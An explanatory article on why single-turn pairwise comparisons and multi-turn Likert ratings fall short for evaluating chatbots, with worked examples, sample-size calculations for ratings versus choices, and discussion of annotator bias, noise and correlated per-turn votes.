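# Why single-turn pairwise and multi-turn Likert human judgments fail to evaluate dialogue systems

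## The two standard ways of asking people to judge a chatbot

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a computer program that converses with a person over several turns. Some dialogue systems have a definite task, such as booking a table, and researchers can check whether they completed it. The quality of open-ended chat is largely a matter of opinion, so researchers ask people to judge it, mostly in one of two ways. In a *single-turn pairwise comparison*, a person reads the start of a conversation and picks the better of two candidate replies. In a *multi-turn Likert rating*, a person usually chats with one bot for a few minutes and then scores the whole conversation on a short numbered scale. Researchers call the people who judge *annotators*, whether they are paid crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users.

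Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, argued that both methods have serious flaws. Their argument depends on details of how each method works.

### Why people do the judging

Automatic scores would be much cheaper than human judgments. The usual ones, borrowed from machine translation and summarisation, compare a system's output with a human-written reference text. BLEU, for instance, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. This is reasonable for translation, where good answers tend to resemble one another, but good replies in a conversation often differ. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. In the original log, the other person refuses and wants to do something active. A model's reply accepts the suggestion and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable,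 but the model's reply gets a BLEU score of zero.

Liu and colleagues then correlated nine automatic scores with human ratings of the same replies. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.36, where 1 means identical orderings. On technical-support conversations, none of the nine correlations differed reliably from zero. Ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95.

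Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) described a 2018 chatbot contest in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*. They found that a bot answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 19.5 for the best entry.

Perplexity, another common measure, captures how improbable a model finds the human reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that perplexity does not account for the replies the model itself would produce. Changing how a model picks its words can therefore change people's opinion of it a good deal while hardly affecting the measure.

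### One trial of each protocol

For a single-turn pairwise comparison, a researcher might start with the log of an online chat between two people, Ana and Ben. Ana says she has just moved to Leeds for a nursing job. Ben asks how she is finding it, and she answers that the hospital is fine but she misses her dog, who is still at her parents' house. The researcher cuts the log there, discards Ben's real reply, and has two chatbots each write his next line. Bot A writes, "Oh, that's hard. What's he like?" Bot B writes, "I love dogs! What do you do for work?" An annotator sees the three opening messages and the two candidate replies in random order and picks one. Most people would pick A, since Ana has already said what she does for work.

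The trial ends there, and the next one starts from a different log. After a few hundred trials, the researcher reports a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred one bot to the other. Humans wrote every line of the history, so neither bot ever had to continue from something it had said itself.

In a multi-turn Likert rating, an annotator chats with a bot and then scores the conversation. (The name comes from the psychologist Rensis Likert, and chatbot researchers use it loosely for any short numbered scale.) Suppose the annotator is asked to play someone who grows tomatoes, has two sons and hates flying. The bot asks about her hobbies, and she tells it about the tomatoes. The chat goes pleasantly for a few messages, but at its fourth turn the bot asks about her hobbies again. After six turns each, the chat ends and she answers the question "How much did you enjoy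 talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. She gives a 3 because the repeated question annoyed her but the rest was nice enough. The researcher collects about a hundred such ratings for each bot and compares the averages.

### Where the protocols came from

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) reports an early and influential pairwise test, which compared a neural network trained on film subtitles with CleverBot, an existing chatbot. Four people saw both bots' answers to 200 questions and, for each question, chose one bot or declared a tie. A verdict counted if three of the four agreed. The network won 97 questions and CleverBot 60, with 20 ties and 23 cases where the judges disagreed. In one of those cases, the bots were asked for the sum of thirty and forty; the network answered sixty, and CleverBot asked what they should talk about. Even in this simple design, the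 network's win rate depends on whether ties and disagreements are counted. It is 62% without them and 48.5% with them.

Vinyals and Le gave their judges a question and no earlier conversation. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (Sordoni, Galley and colleagues, 2015), five annotators read a message and some of the conversation before it, saw two replies in random order, and answered "Which is better?" Jiwei Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used much the same design on 1,000 Twitter exchanges, with five judges per pair and ties allowed. They told the judges to prefer replies specific to the message over generic ones, which matters because their model was built to avoid generic replies.

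When Li, Weston and Roller criticise single-turn pairwise evaluation, they cite Vinyals and Le together with a follow-up by Jiwei Li's group, *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016). The follow-up is an odd example because its judges saw four replies at once, two from each system, and decided which system was more consistent with itself. They were looking for contradictions between two answers, such as a bot claiming to live in the UK and then in Chicago, which no single reply can reveal. Pairwise comparison therefore doesn't have to be limited to one turn, but in *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues observed that most earlier human evaluations covered single turns, often with a shortened history.

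Much of the Likert protocol's usual form comes from a dataset and two contests. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, PersonaChat. Each crowdworker received a short list of invented personal traits and chatted with a partner who had a different list. For the evaluation, the researchers replaced the partner with a chatbot without telling the crowdworker, who then scored the partner from 1 to 5 on fluency, engagingness and consistency. They evaluated each model on 100 dialogues.

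ConvAI2, the 2018 contest, reused this setup with chats of four to six turns and one question about enjoyment, rated from 1 to 4. Dinan and colleagues collected 100 evaluations per model. The winning bot averaged 3.11 and human partners 3.48. See and colleagues expanded the questionnaire to eight items, including interestingness, listening and avoiding repetition. They fixed the length at six turns because annotators could not judge repetition in shorter chats.

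Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, collected ratings from people who owned an Alexa device instead of through a crowdsourcing platform. They asked for a chat, got one of the competing bots at random, and rated it from 1 to 5 stars at the end. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives the question as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" This differs slightly from ConvAI2's question, since a person can enjoy a chat for its novelty without wanting another.

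According to *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020), the Likert score had become the de facto standard by 2020. Researchers used single-turn pairwise comparison mainly to compare one system with another.

### Two choices behind all the designs

A researcher planning a human evaluation has to decide whether annotators will judge each turn or the whole dialogue, and one bot or two at once. Smith and colleagues organise their comparison of methods around these two decisions, and their combinations cover nearly every protocol in the field.

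In some designs, people judge one bot turn by turn. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes an entry in the first ConvAI contest, held in 2017, where users could vote individual replies up or down as they chatted and also scored the full conversation from 1 to 5. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), annotators rate every reply from 1 to 5, and the dialogue's score is the average of those ratings.

Other designs compare two bots over more than one reply. In a *per-turn comparison*, the annotator chats live and, at each of the bots' turns, chooses between two replies, one from each bot. The chosen reply is added to the conversation, so the history becomes a mixture of the two bots that neither would have produced alone. In a *whole-dialogue comparison*, the annotator reads two complete conversations side by side and picks the better bot. Li, Weston and Roller proposed ACUTE-Eval, a method of this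 kind, as their remedy.

| | One bot at a time | Two bots at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Each turn** | Votes or scores for every reply (ConvAI 2017) | Single-turn pairwise comparison, on one reply after a fixed history; per-turn comparison, throughout a live chat |
| **Whole dialogue** | Multi-turn Likert rating (PersonaChat, ConvAI2, Alexa Prize) | Whole-dialogue comparison (ACUTE-Eval) |

The two standard protocols sit at opposite corners of this table. They differ both in what the annotator judges and in how the annotator expresses the judgment. If they disagree about which of two bots is better, a researcher cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the number of turns or the scale is responsible. The designs in the other two corners are useful partly because each differs from either standard protocol in only one way.

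Separately from the distinctions in the table, an annotator can either read a fixed log or take part in the chat. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, call these static and interactive evaluation. Static evaluation takes less time and labour. The annotator commonly judges one reply in a fixed context, but can also read an entire conversation. Researchers generally suppose that interactive evaluation is more reliable, which Finch and Choi present as a hypothesis.

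A participant knows what she was trying to talk about and whether the bot followed, while a reader has to guess. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to rate conversations they had no part in. But logs can be reused, so a team can compare a new bot with conversations that another team collected years before, and several people can judge the same text. In live chat, every annotator gets a different conversation, half of which she wrote, so a low score may reflect the bot, the annotator or an unlucky choice of topic. Readers can also judge *self-chat*, in which one model plays both speakers. This saves the cost of a human partner, but it doesn't test how the bot handles a human's reactions.

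### Bias, noise and what a test can detect

After ConvAI2 ended, its organisers wanted to know why Lost in Conversation had beaten a bot from the company Hugging Face that did much better on the automatic scores. Two annotators from the research team reread a random sample of the chats without knowing which bot was which, and scored them on the same 1–4 scale. The average scores in Dinan and colleagues' account were these:

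| | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who held the chats | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| First rereader | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second rereader | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Everyone preferred the same bot, but the second rereader's average for the winner is below the crowdworkers' average for the loser. Such a gap can come from *annotator bias*, one person's consistent tendency to score higher or lower than others do, though part of it here may come from the difference between reading a conversation and taking part in it. Bias does little harm when the same people score both bots, because it raises or lowers both averages together, but it skews the comparison when strict annotators score one bot and lenient annotators score the other. *Calibration* is a statistical correction that estimates each annotator's bias and removes it from the scores. The ConvAI2 organisers applied such a correction,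 and the ranking of the bots stayed the same.

*Annotator noise* is the scatter that remains in a person's scores after their steady tendency is removed. The same annotator might give a 3 and a 2 to two equally good chats. Calibration cannot remove this noise; only more ratings can average it out. Published results usually mix noise with the annotators' steady tendencies and with real variation between conversations. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 1.0 to 1.4 points for engagingness on their five-point scale, and note that the raters' high variance obscured the subtler differences between their models.

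How much this matters depends on *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If one bot is truly 0.2 points better than another and an experiment has 30% power to detect that difference, it has a 70% chance of missing it. Researchers can increase power by collecting more annotations. A protocol's *sensitivity* is how readily it separates two bots with a given amount of annotation. It is fairer to compare protocols by sensitivity than by power, because with enough annotation almost any protocol will detect a real difference in what it measures.

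A protocol also needs *validity*, meaning that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. If annotators always chose the longer reply, a test could separate bots very efficiently, but it would be measuring length. Jiwei Li and colleagues told annotators to prefer specific replies, which raises a milder version of this problem. Their comparison is good evidence that their model produced more specific replies, but weaker evidence that people would rather talk to it.

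### The criticism of 2019

Li, Weston and Roller grant that single-turn pairwise comparison is quick and cheap, and that it resists scoring bias because a generous annotator is generous to both bots. But an annotator who sees only one reply from each bot cannot notice that a bot repeats itself from turn to turn, which people are known to dislike. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, add that a bot in this test never has to cope with its own earlier replies in the history. Multi-turn Likert ratings cover the full conversation, but Li, Weston and Roller object that each annotator brings a different bias and a different amount of noise, so the averages often fail to show a statistically significant difference. The ratings also take more time and money to collect. Because the first bot an annotator meets tends to influence the later scores, an effect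 known as anchoring, they hold that ratings from different papers are generally not comparable, so each team has to test the older bots again beside its new one.

The critics had experience with the rating method. Weston co-wrote the PersonaChat and ConvAI2 papers, and both Weston and Roller worked on See and colleagues' study. They were also proposing a replacement, which gave them a reason to argue forcefully. Their criticisms need different kinds of evidence. To test the claim about repetition, researchers have to change how a bot behaves over a conversation and see which annotators notice. To test the claim about noise, they have to compare how many judgments each protocol needs to distinguish the same two bots. The claim about anchoring requires experiments on the annotators.

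## What a single reply and a single final score leave out

A single-turn comparison and a rating of a whole conversation measure different things, so a bot can do well on one and badly on the other. The complaint about repetition is one example of this mismatch.

### What each protocol estimates

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish static from interactive tests by where the next input comes from. In a static test, the researcher fixes the conversation histories in advance, so the bot's reply doesn't affect later inputs. In an interactive test, the next input depends on the reply, so a clarifying question from the bot may lead the user to supply a fact that would otherwise not have come up.

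Single-turn pairwise comparison is static. Call the collection of human conversations *D* and one history taken from it *h*. For two bots A and B, the win rate estimates

*W*(A, B) = the average, over histories *h* in *D*, of the chance that an annotator prefers A's reply to B's.

A multi-turn rating is interactive. Call one conversation between A and a person *c*, and the person's opinion of it *Q*(*c*). Leaving aside annotator bias and noise, the average rating estimates

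*S*(A) = the average of *Q*(*c*) over the conversations that A and its partners produce together.

What a user experiences is much closer to *S* than to *W*, and there are two separate gaps between them.

People wrote every line of the histories in *D*, whereas the bot writes half of a live chat. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, point out that a static test measures how well a model answers a correct context, but not how well it adapts as a conversation develops. If a bot misreads a message at its second turn in a live chat, its third reply has to continue from that mistake.

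The other gap is that *W* averages over isolated replies, while *Q* is an opinion of the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues hold that a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its parts. *Beyond Single-Turn*, however, writes the goal of a conversation as a sum of turn values. That can work if a turn's value may depend on everything before it, so that a joke is worth less the third time it is told.

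Most researchers were evaluating single replies when Li, Weston and Roller wrote their paper. Finch and Choi surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chat published from 2018 onwards. Sixteen used static human evaluation and two used interactive evaluation, with one paper using both.

### A bot with one good reply

Suppose bot R answers every message with "That sounds like it really matters to you. What happened next?" This is a good reply to almost any human-written history, worth 7 points out of 10. Bot V writes something new each time, scoring 8 points after 40% of histories and 5 after the rest. V's replies average 6.2 points, and if annotators always pick the better reply, R wins 60% of single-turn trials.

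We now assume that each bot holds a six-turn chat. The stock reply loses one point for each time it has already appeared, and the chat's score is the sum of its turn scores.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot R | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| Bot V (average) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 37.2 |

R is still ahead after two turns, falls behind at the third and finishes ten points down. This result hardly depends on the size of the penalty. If each earlier use subtracts *d* points, R's total is 42 − 15*d*, which is lower than V's whenever *d* is above 0.32. Running more single-turn trials would not help, because they would only estimate the 60% more precisely.

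*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from a neural chatbot trained on film dialogue. In a single-turn test, the bot answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which is a good reply. In a live chat, a user told the same bot about feeling sad. It answered "no", and when the user insisted, it apologised twice and added that it didn't want to know. The user then called it weird and got "i'm sorry" again. This last exchange is identical to the single-turn one, but the earlier apologies make it clear that the bot is repeating itself. Later experiments measured how much people mind such repetition.

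### Other faults that need several turns

Self-contradiction can grow faster than repetition, because any two replies may clash. If a bot invents a detail about itself in every reply, six replies contain 15 pairs of details. If each pair has an independent 5% chance of contradiction, about 54% of six-turn chats will contain at least one. A single-turn trial shows the annotator only one detail, so they have nothing to compare it with and may well reward it for being specific.

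Forgetting earlier turns can also reverse how two models rank. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 language models the same requests in two forms, either spread over a conversation or put into a single message with the necessary context. Llama-2-chat-13B scored higher than Vicuna-13B on the single messages (7.55 to 7.10 out of 10) but lower in conversation (5.47 to 6.45). Nearly all of that deficit came from tasks that relied on something in the first turn, such as a standing instruction. On those tasks, Llama's score fell from 7.51 to 3.66. GPT-4 and simple rules did the scoring, and the tasks were not casual chat, so this is evidence of how the models behave, not of what human judges notice.

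When a bot ends every reply with a question, each question may seem friendly and relevant, even to someone who has read the chat so far, but after six of them the user can feel interviewed. Judging replies one at a time can miss this problem, and counting turns would not reveal it either. Roller and colleagues warn that bots that often ask for clarification will have longer conversations and more frustrated users.

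The bots in these examples are weak or invented, but much stronger models are also affected by their own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its first answer, it carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code and introduced a bug. It wrote the code correctly when that answer was left out of the history. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), five models answered questions about images. When they could see the earlier dialogue, they tended to repeat and extend their previous claims, and they described less of each image.

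Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect more directly on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write its final answer again. On tasks graded as right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Some answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, but in a smaller check on one model, reruns with edited histories did clearly better than reruns with unedited ones. A model's earlier replies can therefore improve or worsen its final answer, and a test on human-written histories misses both effects.

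### Choosing at every turn of a live chat

Per-turn comparison seems to avoid these limits, since the annotator keeps choosing between the two bots throughout a live chat. Smith and colleagues used six-turn chats and asked crowdworkers which reply they would prefer in a long conversation.

The method would correctly rank bot R below bot V. Suppose annotators choose R's stock reply 60% of the time until it has entered the chat, and never after that. The chance that it enters within six turns is 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%, so R wins about one turn per conversation and V wins the other five.

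But the annotator has only had a pleasant chat with V in which R's best line appeared once, and nobody has had a conversation with R. The mixed history is also better than either bot's own would be, because the annotator discards the worse reply at every turn. A bot that writes a very bad second reply doesn't have to recover from it, since the other bot's reply takes its place.

Consistency also becomes hard to assign. If A's winning reply mentions a cat, B receives that line as though B had written it. B's next reply may fit the mention of the cat, making B appear more consistent than it is. If B instead mentions being allergic to cats, the annotator will blame B for contradicting a claim it never made. Per-turn comparison thus estimates how often people prefer A's next reply in a conversation that A and B wrote jointly. This is closer to *S* than *W* is, but still differs from *S*.

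The researcher must also decide how to combine the turns. If a bot wins four turns out of six in every chat, its win rate is 67% when averaging the turns, but 100% when counting each chat as a win for the bot that won more turns. Smith and colleagues calculated win rates both ways. They could also track the win rate from turn to turn, which is impossible with a single final score.

### One number for a whole conversation

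A final rating avoids the problem of mixed histories because the annotator talks to one bot, which has to deal with its own mistakes and with whatever the annotator brings up. But the annotator must compress the whole conversation into one number. The tomato grower gave her chat a 3 because the bot asked about her hobbies twice. Someone else might give the same score to a bot that never repeated itself but was slightly dull throughout, even though the two bots need different repairs.

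Finch and Choi's data show how much one number can merge. One of the two, an expert in dialogue systems, rated 100 Alexa Prize conversations from 1 to 5 for overall quality and on seven separate qualities. The 36 conversations with the lowest overall score averaged 5.00 for grammar and 4.94 for consistency, but only 1.94 for relevance. A developer who saw only the overall score of 1 could easily have worked on the wrong thing. (Grammar and consistency varied little because the team had written many of the bot's replies by hand.)

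A final score also reveals little about when a conversation went wrong, and raters may not weigh all parts of the conversation equally. Psychologists have found that first and last impressions can count for more than those in the middle. When Smith and colleagues had annotators judge each reply and then rate the whole chat, judgments of later replies predicted the final rating more strongly than judgments of earlier ones, which suggests a bias towards recent turns. A bot that starts badly and improves might therefore outscore one that starts well and gets worse, even if their replies are equally good on average.

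Researchers can recover some of the lost detail by asking annotators for more than one overall score. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest whose annotators answered separate questions about whole dialogues, including whether the bot was consistent, gave diverse replies and recovered from errors. Asking separate questions helps identify the kind of fault but not the turn where it occurred. Kulikov and colleagues asked annotators to mark the good and bad exchanges in addition to giving an overall score, which locates the turns that annotators noticed.

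Finding the turn that caused a failure requires an intervention. In a second experiment, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced one earlier reply at a time, then resent the user's remaining messages and had the model answer them again. Among 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than on the single-message version of the same task, 63.7% improved after at least one of these replacements, though most individual replacements changed nothing. The method depends on tasks with a checkable result and on a user who sends the same messages whatever the model replies, whereas a person chatting for pleasure would have answered the new replies differently.

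### The case for fixed histories

The main advantage of static tests is experimental control. If one annotator tells bot A about a bereavement and another tells bot B about pizza, the two ratings differ for reasons unrelated to the bots. When both bots answer the same message, the topic and the partner are the same. In the static half of the contest that Mehri and colleagues describe, annotators judged 33 systems on the same 100 histories. *StructFlowBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns, uses curated histories to reduce noise and make models comparable.

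Many faults, such as rudeness or irrelevance, are also visible in a single reply, and single-turn trials are an inexpensive way to find them. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of users' later messages in real conversations with AI assistants can be answered without any of the earlier conversation. Casual chat may well depend more on what came before.

A fixed conversation history can also be long and challenging. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 273 conversations for *MultiChallenge* to provoke failures involving memory and consistency, and judged only the reply to the last message. In one, the assistant has explained that an e-reader must be registered after it connects to wifi. The user later says that the e-reader is connected and all that's left is to choose a book. A model that agrees contradicts the earlier instructions. In another, a user mentions a girlfriend's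 nut allergy while asking about restaurants, then asks for dessert recipes, which the judge only has to check for nuts.

Single-turn tests can detect forgetting and contradiction if the researcher writes a conversation history that prompts these errors, which weakens the claim that such tests cannot detect multi-turn faults. But they don't measure how often a bot fails in ordinary use, especially here, because the team kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models had failed. The model being tested may also have to stay consistent with statements that a different model wrote.

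Bot R's repetition would still go undetected, since its stock reply appears in nobody else's conversations. A researcher could expose it by cutting off one of R's own chats after the third repetition and asking both bots to continue. Judges would then see how bad R's fourth repetition is, but V would be continuing a conversation that R had spoiled. To judge each bot in a history it helped write, the researcher has to let the conversations differ in topic and partner too, and averaging out those differences takes more judgments.

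## How many judgments ratings and choices need

Li, Weston and Roller object to Likert ratings partly because an experiment can need too many of them. If some annotators are stricter than others and each is a little inconsistent, a researcher may run out of money before collecting enough ratings to detect a real difference between two bots. A simple statistical model predicts how many ratings or choices an experiment needs.

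### The parts of a score

Suppose annotator *j* chats with bot *i* and scores the conversation. The model treats the score as a sum:

score = *q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*

Here *q*ᵢ is the bot's quality, the average score it would get from all possible annotators over many conversations. The bias *b*ⱼ is above zero for a lenient annotator and below zero for a strict one. The noise *e* is everything else, including luck with the topic, and takes a new value in every conversation. Bias and noise are independent, and each averages zero. Their standard deviations (SDs) describe how widely they vary, with about two thirds of values lying within one SD of the average.

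Kulikov and colleagues used a model of this form for scores from 1 to 4, as part of a Bayesian calibration. They initially assumed that bias and noise each have an SD of 1, which together would give scores an SD of about 1.4. The raw scores for each bot had SDs between 0.86 and 0.98, so the true SDs of bias and noise were probably smaller than 1.

To see what bias does, take bot A with a quality of 3.4 and bot B with a quality of 3.0. A strict annotator with a bias of −1 rates A, and a lenient one with a bias of +1 rates B. Ignoring noise, A gets 2.4 and B gets 4.0, so the worse bot seems far better. If one annotator rates both bots, the difference between the two scores is

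(*q*ᴀ + *b* + *e*ᴀ) − (*q*ʙ + *b* + *e*ʙ) = *q*ᴀ − *q*ʙ + *e*ᴀ − *e*ʙ

and the bias has cancelled. An annotator who simply chooses the better bot also makes this subtraction, in effect, but reports only whether the answer is positive or negative. The choice removes the bias and discards the size of the difference. The noise remains, and there are now two helpings of it.

### One case, four designs

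Suppose the true gap between the bots is 0.4 points and the noise has an SD of 1. The researcher will report a difference only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a test on two equally good bots would give a false alarm 5% of the time. They want 80% power, the usual minimum.

If separate groups of annotators rate the two bots, the number of ratings needed for each bot is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(*s*² + *t*²) / *g*²

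where *s* is the SD of the noise, *t* the SD of the bias and *g* the gap. The figure 1.96 sets the 5% threshold, and 0.84 adds the margin for 80% power. The squared bracket comes to 7.85. With no annotator bias, *n* is 7.85 × 2 / 0.16, or about 98. If bias also has an SD of 1 and each annotator rates one bot once, *n* doubles to about 196.

If each annotator rates both bots, the researcher can analyse the difference between each annotator's two ratings. These differences have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 2, whatever the annotators' biases, so the experiment needs 7.85 × 2 / 0.16, or about 98 annotators.

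For a forced choice, the annotator prefers A whenever 0.4 + *e*ᴀ − *e*ʙ is above zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens 61% of the time. The number of choices needed to tell a win rate *p* from 50% is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

which gives about 156 for the unrounded win rate of 61.14%.

| Design | Annotators | Judgments | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
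| Each annotator rates one bot; no bias | 196 | 196 ratings | 196 |
| Each annotator rates one bot; bias SD of 1 | 392 | 392 ratings | 392 |
| Each annotator rates both bots | 98 | 196 ratings | 196 |
| Each annotator chooses between the bots | 156 | 156 choices | 312 |

So the critics are right that annotator bias can double the number of ratings. But the doubling happens because different people rate the two bots, and a researcher can avoid it while keeping the numbered scale. Rating both bots takes 98 annotators, whereas choosing takes 156, because someone who slightly prefers A and someone who finds B unbearable cast the same vote. (Rating both has its own risk, since the first chat may influence the second score.)

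Discarding the size of each preference can also change which system is judged better. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that people may not want a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. A bot that is slightly better than its rival in 95% of conversations and abusive in the other 5% could have a win rate of 95%.

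### When choices need fewer dialogues

In the table, choices need fewer dialogues than separate groups of raters when bias is large and more when there is none. The switch comes at a definite amount of bias. For a small gap *g*, the win rate exceeds 50% by about *g* / (2*s*√π). Putting this into the formula for choices gives 7.85 × π*s*² / *g*² pairs, and each pair contains two dialogues. The two totals are therefore

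choices: 7.85 × 2π*s*² / *g*² dialogues

separate ratings: 7.85 × 4(*s*² + *t*²) / *g*² dialogues

Choices need fewer when 2π*s*² is less than 4(*s*² + *t*²), which means that

*t*² / *s*² > π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57

The variance of the bias has to exceed about 57% of the variance of the noise, so the SD of the bias has to be at least three quarters of the SD of the noise. If each annotator rates both bots, choices always need about 57% more people than ratings do in this model.

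This threshold is an original calculation rather than a published result. It assumes that each dialogue is used in only one judgment, that an annotator's bias shifts both bots' scores equally, that comparing is exactly as noisy as rating, and that there are no ties. It also ignores the rounding of scores to whole numbers.

Some published estimates suggest that bias is often below the threshold. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) fitted a more detailed model to six sets of human ratings, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For replies in Reddit conversations, annotators' general leniency had an SD of 0.11 and the leftover noise had an SD of 0.23, so the ratio of variances was 0.23. The highest ratio was 0.34, for translations, and in three datasets the estimated SD of leniency was zero. But the model also gave each annotator a separate tendency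 for each system, which may have absorbed some of the leniency. The annotators were also judging finished texts, and people may differ more in leniency after a live chat.

Assuming equal noise probably puts choices at a disadvantage. In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) often found significantly more noise in each score than in each comparison. In the model above, if comparing reduces the SD of the noise by a fifth, choices do as well as separate ratings even when annotators have no bias. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that an annotator's bias may also change over time. A choice made in one sitting still cancels such a bias, which would not fully cancel between two ratings given a week apart.

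However, ties can also make ranking less reliable than rating. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), 60 annotators judged summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale and by ranking. Ranking was faster and more reliable for coherence, but the scale was more reliable for repetition. Most summaries hardly repeated anything and got the top score, but the ranking task did not allow ties, so annotators had to order summaries that were equally good. If two chatbots rarely repeat themselves, forced choices about repetition may likewise be close to random.

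Judgments also take different amounts of time. Smith and colleagues report the average working time and the average number of judgments for each of their methods. Dividing the time by the number of judgments gives about four minutes for a chat in which the annotator also marked every reply, about nine minutes for a chat with per-turn choices, and just over one minute for a choice between two finished conversations. Choosing between finished conversations is faster partly because someone else has already held them. For a team with logs to reuse, 156 of these choices could take much less annotator time than having 98 people each hold two new chats.

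### Why close contests are expensive

The same formulas give how many judgments are needed to detect other differences. The table assumes a noise SD of 1, and the gap in each row is the one that would produce that row's win rate.

| True win rate | Gap in points | Choices | Ratings per bot, no bias | Ratings per bot, bias SD of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 783 | 497 | 994 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 194 | 122 | 245 |
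| 65% | 0.54 | 85 | 53 | 106 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 47 | 29 | 57 |

Detecting a 70% win rate takes 47 choices, but detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of choices needed, so a team improving a good bot in small steps needs far larger experiments than one comparing a good bot with a bad one.

In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. An experiment with 100 people has more than 80% power to detect that preference, but one with 25 people has only about 30%.

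Careless annotators raise the number of judgments needed. *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) removed the annotations of workers whose answers had no reliable relation to anyone else's, which were about 7% of the total. If 7% of votes are random, a true win rate of 61% looks like 60%, and the number of choices needed rises from 156 to about 181.

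### Several votes from one conversation

A per-turn comparison collects six votes from a six-turn chat, but those votes tend to agree because the same person casts them all, on the same topic. If that person likes long replies, the bot with longer replies may win all six turns. Asking annotators to choose between replies cancels their general leniency, but not preferences like this one. Smith and colleagues had an average of 231 votes for each per-turn comparison and only 68 ratings for each bot on each question, but the 231 votes came from roughly 38 conversations.

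Let *m* be the number of votes per conversation and ρ the correlation between any two of them. If one vote has variance *v*, the sum of *m* votes has variance *mv* from the votes themselves and *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* from the pairs. The total is *mv* times

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the *design effect*. The researcher has to multiply the required number of votes by this factor. With six turns and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, and six votes carry as much information as three independent ones. If the votes always agree, the factor is 6 and the last five add nothing.

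Suppose a researcher needs 156 independent choices for 80% power but collects 156 votes from 26 six-turn chats. If votes within the same chat have a correlation of 0.2, the 156 votes are worth only 78 independent ones. A test that accounts for this correlation would have about 50% power, and the researcher would need 52 chats to reach 80%. A test that treats all the votes as independent would find a difference between two equally good bots about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

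A researcher can avoid the problem by counting each conversation once, as a win for the bot that won more of its turns. If A wins each turn with a probability of 61% and the votes are independent, it wins the majority of five turns 70% of the time. The higher figure does not mean the bots differ more, so win rates by conversation should not be compared with win rates by turn. The researcher would need about 46 conversations, or 230 votes, compared with 156 if every vote counted separately. However, the test remains valid even if votes within a conversation are correlated, though each majority is then weaker evidence of which bot is better.

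The same problem arises when a few annotators judge many texts. Steen and Markert simulated experiments in which all the summarisation systems were equally good and each of 100 documents received three judgments. When the same three annotators made all the judgments, ordinary significance tests found a difference in about 40% of the experiments, instead of the intended 5%, because they didn't account for the annotators' individual tastes. Even with 60 annotators, the rate was about three percentage points too high.

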